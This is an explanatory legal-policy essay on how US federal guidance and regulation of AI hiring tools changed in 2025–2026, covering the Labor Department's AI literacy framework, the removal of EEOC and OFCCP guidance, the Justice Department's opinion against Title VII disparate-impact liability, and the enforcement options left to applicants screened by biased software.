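For workers, the main weakness of the principles is that employers face no penalty for ignoring them. The wording is also weakest where workers have the most to lose, since it says employers should retrain workers where "feasible" and "consider" sharing the gains with them, though the department had no general power to demand more. Collective bargaining could make the advice enforceable, but most private-sector workers do not have a union.

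### What the department has told employers since January 2025

Under Trump, the department has continued to advise employers on AI, but mainly about training. In August 2025 it encouraged states and localities to spend federal workforce funds on AI skills. On February 13, 2026 it issued an AI literacy framework, which it described as voluntary guidance (U.S. Department of Labor, 2026). The framework's audience includes employers, workers, training providers and state agencies.

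*The Department of Labor's Artificial Intelligence Literacy Framework* sets out five things workers should learn: how AI works, what it can be used for, how to direct it, how to evaluate its output and how to use it responsibly. It advises employers to look for tasks where AI could help their staff, decide how much people in each role need to know, provide hands-on practice and set clear internal rules on appropriate use.

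Both administrations favored training and human judgment, but their concerns differed. In 2024 human oversight meant that a person should check what AI recommended about a worker, while in 2026 it means that workers should check what AI produces for them and remain responsible for the result. The advice on data has shifted from limiting what employers collect about workers to teaching workers not to enter confidential information into AI tools. Fisher Phillips' *Labor Department Shows Employers How to Boost AI Literacy for Workers* notes that the new framework does not discuss worker protections or safeguards against discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, one of the policies behind the framework, does not discuss worker protections either.

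Some lawyers still expect the department to take an interest in how employers use AI to make decisions. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Pickles, Trulock and Bahou (2026) called the department's recent actions a preview of regulatory priorities and advised meaningful human review when AI screens applicants. The advice is sensible, but the literacy framework is weak evidence for the prediction because it contains no guidance on screening applicants.

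The department has also launched a free AI course by text message and, in late April 2026, a website to help organizations develop AI apprenticeships. In May it was still preparing a research hub to study AI's effects on job creation, displacement and wages. Keith Sonderling became acting secretary in April, and Trump nominated him for the permanent post in June. According to PLANADVISER's *Labor Secretary Nominee Sonderling Faces Senate Questions on Ethics, AI*, he was an EEOC commissioner from September 2020 to August 2024, so he was there when the agency issued both of its main AI documents.

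## How the measures were withdrawn and what still binds employers

The government withdrew its earlier advice to employers before the Labor Department began promoting AI literacy. The steps it took had different effects, though people often call them all "rescission". Trump revoked two executive orders. Agencies took guidance off their websites, which changed what employers could read but not what the law required of them. In August 2026 the Labor Department also repealed regulations that had bound federal contractors. The discrimination statutes stayed in force throughout.

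### The end of two executive orders

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made American dominance in AI federal policy. According to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025), the new order told agencies to revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with it. That instruction covered the Labor Department's principles and OFCCP's guide but, read literally, not the EEOC's two main AI documents, which the commission had published before Biden signed his order.

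Executive Order 14110 had imposed no duties on private employers, so its revocation removed none. Executive Order 14173 of January 21 mattered far more for federal contractors. It revoked Executive Order 11246, which ended OFCCP's authority over discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin. According to the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), Trump also told the office to stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action and to stop encouraging them to balance their workforces by race or sex.

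OFCCP kept its work on disability and veterans, which rests on acts of Congress that a president cannot revoke. Its AI guide had told contractors to validate any selection tool with an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group, but from January 21 OFCCP could no longer enforce that requirement. The guide stayed online for at least ten more days.

### Guidance removed without a vote

The EEOC removed AI guidance from its website on January 27, 2025, under its new acting chair, Andrea Lucas. The Labor Department first marked some of its material as possibly outdated. By late February nearly all of it was gone, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten*. The table combines the two law firms' accounts.

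| Document | Status on January 31, 2025 | Status in late February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC on disability (May 2022) | Not mentioned | Removed |
| EEOC on adverse impact (May 2023) | Removed on January 27 | Removed |
| Labor Department bulletin on pay and other laws (April 2024) | Not mentioned | Removed |
| OFCCP guide for contractors (April 2024) | Online | Removed |
| AI & Inclusive Hiring Framework (September 2024) | Marked as possibly outdated | Not mentioned |
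| Labor Department best practices (October 2024) | Marked as possibly outdated | Removed |

The EEOC also took down a December 2024 fact sheet on wearable devices, which had warned that tracking an employee's heart rate or fatigue could violate the ADA.

Neither law firm reports a vote or published notice for any of these removals. The EEOC did not need a vote to remove technical assistance, and it could not have held one for much of 2025. Trump had removed two Democratic commissioners, and the EEOC lacked a quorum until October 27, 2025, according to Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Scraps Internal Voting Procedures*.

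The EEOC removed its AI documents without a recorded decision, but it held votes on its more formal guidance. Once it had a quorum, it voted on January 22, 2026 to rescind its guidance on workplace harassment. Manatt's *EEOC Eliminates 2024 Harassment Guidance* describes how Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal voted against this and tried to postpone the decision so that the public could comment. The EEOC also voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records.

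Employers' duties under the statutes stayed the same. What employers lost was the agencies' explanation of how those laws apply to software.

### The regulations that the Labor Department repealed

On July 1, 2025, the Labor Department proposed repealing the rules under Executive Order 11246. It published the final rule on August 21, 2026, and the repeal took effect on October 26.

The repeal included 41 CFR part 60-3, the department's own copy of the Uniform Guidelines. The department said this did not affect how other agencies interpret or apply theirs. It also repealed a regulation that barred contractors from practices with an unjustified disparate impact by sex. Another repealed rule had required contractors to keep hiring records for up to two years and to identify each applicant's sex, race and ethnicity where possible. An auditor would have needed those records to calculate a screening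 tool's selection rates.

Most contractors had dropped their affirmative action programs for race and sex by the time of the repeal, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* (2026).

Two other rules the department published the same day changed OFCCP's remaining work. Contractors no longer have to aim for a workforce in which 7 percent of people have disabilities, or ask every applicant whether they have a disability. OFCCP argued that the ADA forbids contractors from asking this. But without the answers, contractors will find it even harder to tell whether a screening tool rejects disabled people unusually often. The rule for veterans changed less, and contractors must still collect data on veterans who apply.

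Contractors with at least 50 employees must still have a written plan for recruiting disabled people if they have a contract of at least $50,000, and one for recruiting veterans if they have a contract of at least $200,000. OFCCP still investigates complaints from both groups, but it accepts none under Executive Order 11246, according to Ogletree.

OFCCP does much less checking on its own initiative. *Disability Employment*, released by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) on October 6, 2026, recommended better monitoring of contractors and better guidance for them. Newhouse (2026), in *Labor has mostly stopped checking whether federal contractors are following disability rules*, reported GAO's finding that OFCCP has no plans to restart routine audits. The lack of audits matters especially for hiring software, because rejected applicants may not know that software screened them and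 so may not complain.

### The Justice Department's argument against disparate-impact liability

Then, in April 2025, Trump ordered the government, in Executive Order 14281, to reconsider investigations based on disparate impact, the legal rule behind much of the guidance. The Justice Department and the EEOC made most of the resulting changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026). In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department repealed parts of its regulations under Title VI, the civil rights law for organizations that receive federal money.

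Disparate-impact liability is harder to eliminate under Title VII than under Title VI. Congress never wrote it into Title VI, but added it to Title VII in 1991, so neither a president nor an agency can repeal it there. On February 2, 2026, Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the Title VII provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated June 9 and signed by T. Elliot Gaiser and his deputy Joshua Craddock, concluded that they were not.

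Gaiser and Craddock argued that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results, and that liability for unequal results pushes employers into unequal treatment. Nearly every hiring criterion affects some group more than another, they argued, so an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to watch its racial balance and adjust for it. Their main example was *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven discarded its promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. They concluded that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers to do so.

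Gaiser and Craddock read disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, not as a separate wrong. They chose this reading, rather than concluding that the 1991 provisions are void, because government lawyers are supposed to avoid a reading that raises serious constitutional problems when the statute has another plausible meaning. They relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

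On this reading, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the gap. The employer then only has to show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Common requirements such as aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. To win after that, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative with a smaller impact would work equally well, taking cost into account.

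The attack on the Uniform Guidelines follows from this lower standard. The Guidelines list "essential" items for an employer to document when it validates a tool. Gaiser and Craddock counted 34 for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study. They argued that if Title VII requires only a rational business reason, the EEOC has no right to demand so much more.

The presumption in favor of common requirements is the hardest part to reconcile with existing law. Title VII makes the employer demonstrate that a practice is "job related for the position in question". In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court rejected a high school diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. The new opinion presumes that diploma requirements and aptitude tests are job-related. Gaiser and Craddock replied that there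 was at least a serious risk that Duke Power had meant to discriminate, since it had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company.

The new reading would help an employer whose résumé screener advances women at 60% of the rate for men because of a rule against gaps in work history. The employer would need only a plausible link between steady employment and good job performance, not a validation study.

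The EEOC's 2023 warning about rejected versions of an algorithm remains more valid. If an employer's records showed that a rejected version predicted performance just as well, cost no more and advanced more women, they would come close to the proof Gaiser and Craddock demand. The employer would still win if the comparison was reasonably debatable.

An employer that switched to that second version because it advanced more women could also face a claim from rejected men. Gaiser and Craddock treated refusing an equally good alternative as a sign of discrimination, but they also treated a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. They cited a ruling that applied *Ricci*'s logic to sex. In 2023, however, the EEOC had told employers that they could generally make such changes during development.

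The opinion does not address age discrimination law because the Constitution does not treat age like race. It interprets Title VII, not the ADA, so it does not affect disability claims either.

### Burrows's reply

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it issued its AI documents, rejected the opinion in September 2026. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) argues that the law does not force employers to favor anyone, because it forbids only unjustified disparate impact. An employer may keep a requirement that produces a gap between groups if the job calls for it and no less discriminatory alternative exists. Burrows added that the law protects people of every race and both sexes, and that *Callais*, which concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing an electoral district, has little to do with neutral hiring rules.

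Gaiser and Craddock agree with Burrows about equal protection, insisting that white and male workers can also bring disparate-impact claims, but they disagree with her about what counts as a justification. Burrows cited a trucking company that rejected women as drivers because of a test, although many of them had done the work successfully before. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and in 2021 the EEOC obtained relief for the women. Under the Justice Department's reading, the company might have kept its test by offering a plausible connection to driving a truck.

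Burrows also said that the department had no evidence for its claim about employers' behavior. This is a slight overstatement, because New Haven did what Gaiser and Craddock described. But the two offered no data on how often employers do this. New Haven also lost its case, so the law already deters such responses.

She also made a practical argument that AI vendors often promise their products predict who will do a job well, and the prospect of having to prove it in court gives vendors and employers a reason to check. A low standard for business necessity would weaken that incentive, because the owner of a product that screened people out for irrelevant reasons could defend it successfully with a reasonable explanation of why it should work.

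### Whom the opinion binds

Gaiser and Craddock addressed their opinion to the EEOC's chair but did not say whom it binds. By custom, executive agencies follow the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions, but judges, states and private plaintiffs do not have to.

The EEOC's position was once less certain because Congress created it as an independent commission. But the Supreme Court confirmed in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove certain officials without cause, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* in Today's General Counsel. After that June 2026 decision, the White House began coordinating the regulatory plans of independent agencies, according to Ogletree. In any case, Lucas does not appear to want to resist. She requested the opinion and later cited it at a commission meeting, where she said a future proposal would address the issues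 it raised, according to Seyfarth.

Other agencies have moved faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring rules, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31, 2026. NT Lakis noted that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

### The Uniform Guidelines in late 2026

The EEOC's copy of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, 29 CFR part 1607, matters most to private employers. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the commission plans to repeal it in two parts. The commission projected a final rule repealing the sections on adverse impact and validation in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027 without public comment. It planned only a proposal to repeal the record-keeping requirements, on which the public could comment.

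The split reflects the EEOC's limited rulemaking power under Title VII. That power covers record-keeping, as the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* confirms, but not validation. The advice on validation is only an interpretation, so the commission can withdraw it more easily than the record-keeping rules.

By October 2026 the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes this step as bringing the rescission close to completion. The commission had apparently not published a final rule by early December, so its copy of the guidance remains in force. The record-keeping requirements may last longer, because the White House budget office renewed its approval of them for another three years on June 24, 2026 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

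Some employers may regret losing the Guidelines. National Law Review points out that they gave employers an accepted method of defending a test, although the Justice Department regards them as a burden. Once they are gone, an employer will still have to show that its screener is job-related, but without an official explanation of how to do so. Judges may continue to use the old validation principles because decades of case law and testing science support them. An employer that throws away its validation records could therefore destroy its best evidence.

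### Who could act on a biased screener now

Suppose a woman learns that a résumé screener rejected her and that it passes women at 60 percent of the rate for men. OFCCP can no longer act on that disparity, even if the employer is a federal contractor. The agency could still investigate a complaint that the same screener penalized someone for an employment gap caused by a disability.

The EEOC can still legally act on her charge, but it is unlikely to pursue a case that rests only on adverse impact while its leaders accept the Justice Department's view. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 increases scrutiny of employers that consider race or sex, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The EEOC's reluctance to pursue adverse impact cases would not apply if evidence showed that someone had deliberately set the screener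 to reject women, because that is disparate treatment.

She could sue the employer herself, even if the EEOC declined to act, but she would first have to file a charge with the commission. The employer would probably cite the June 2026 opinion, which the judge could reject. In practice, she would struggle to get the selection rates and the developer's test records, which a federal investigator could have requested for her. *Mobley v. Workday* shows that private plaintiffs can get such claims past the early stages of a case, and the opinion does not cover the age claims in that case.

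A state agency may be a job applicant's best chance of official help, depending on where she lives. Several states actively enforce their own disparate-impact standards, and some jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Cooley, Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, effective 2026. An employer that uses one screener across the country therefore has to meet the rules of the strictest state where it hires, whatever the EEOC decides about the Uniform Guidelines.
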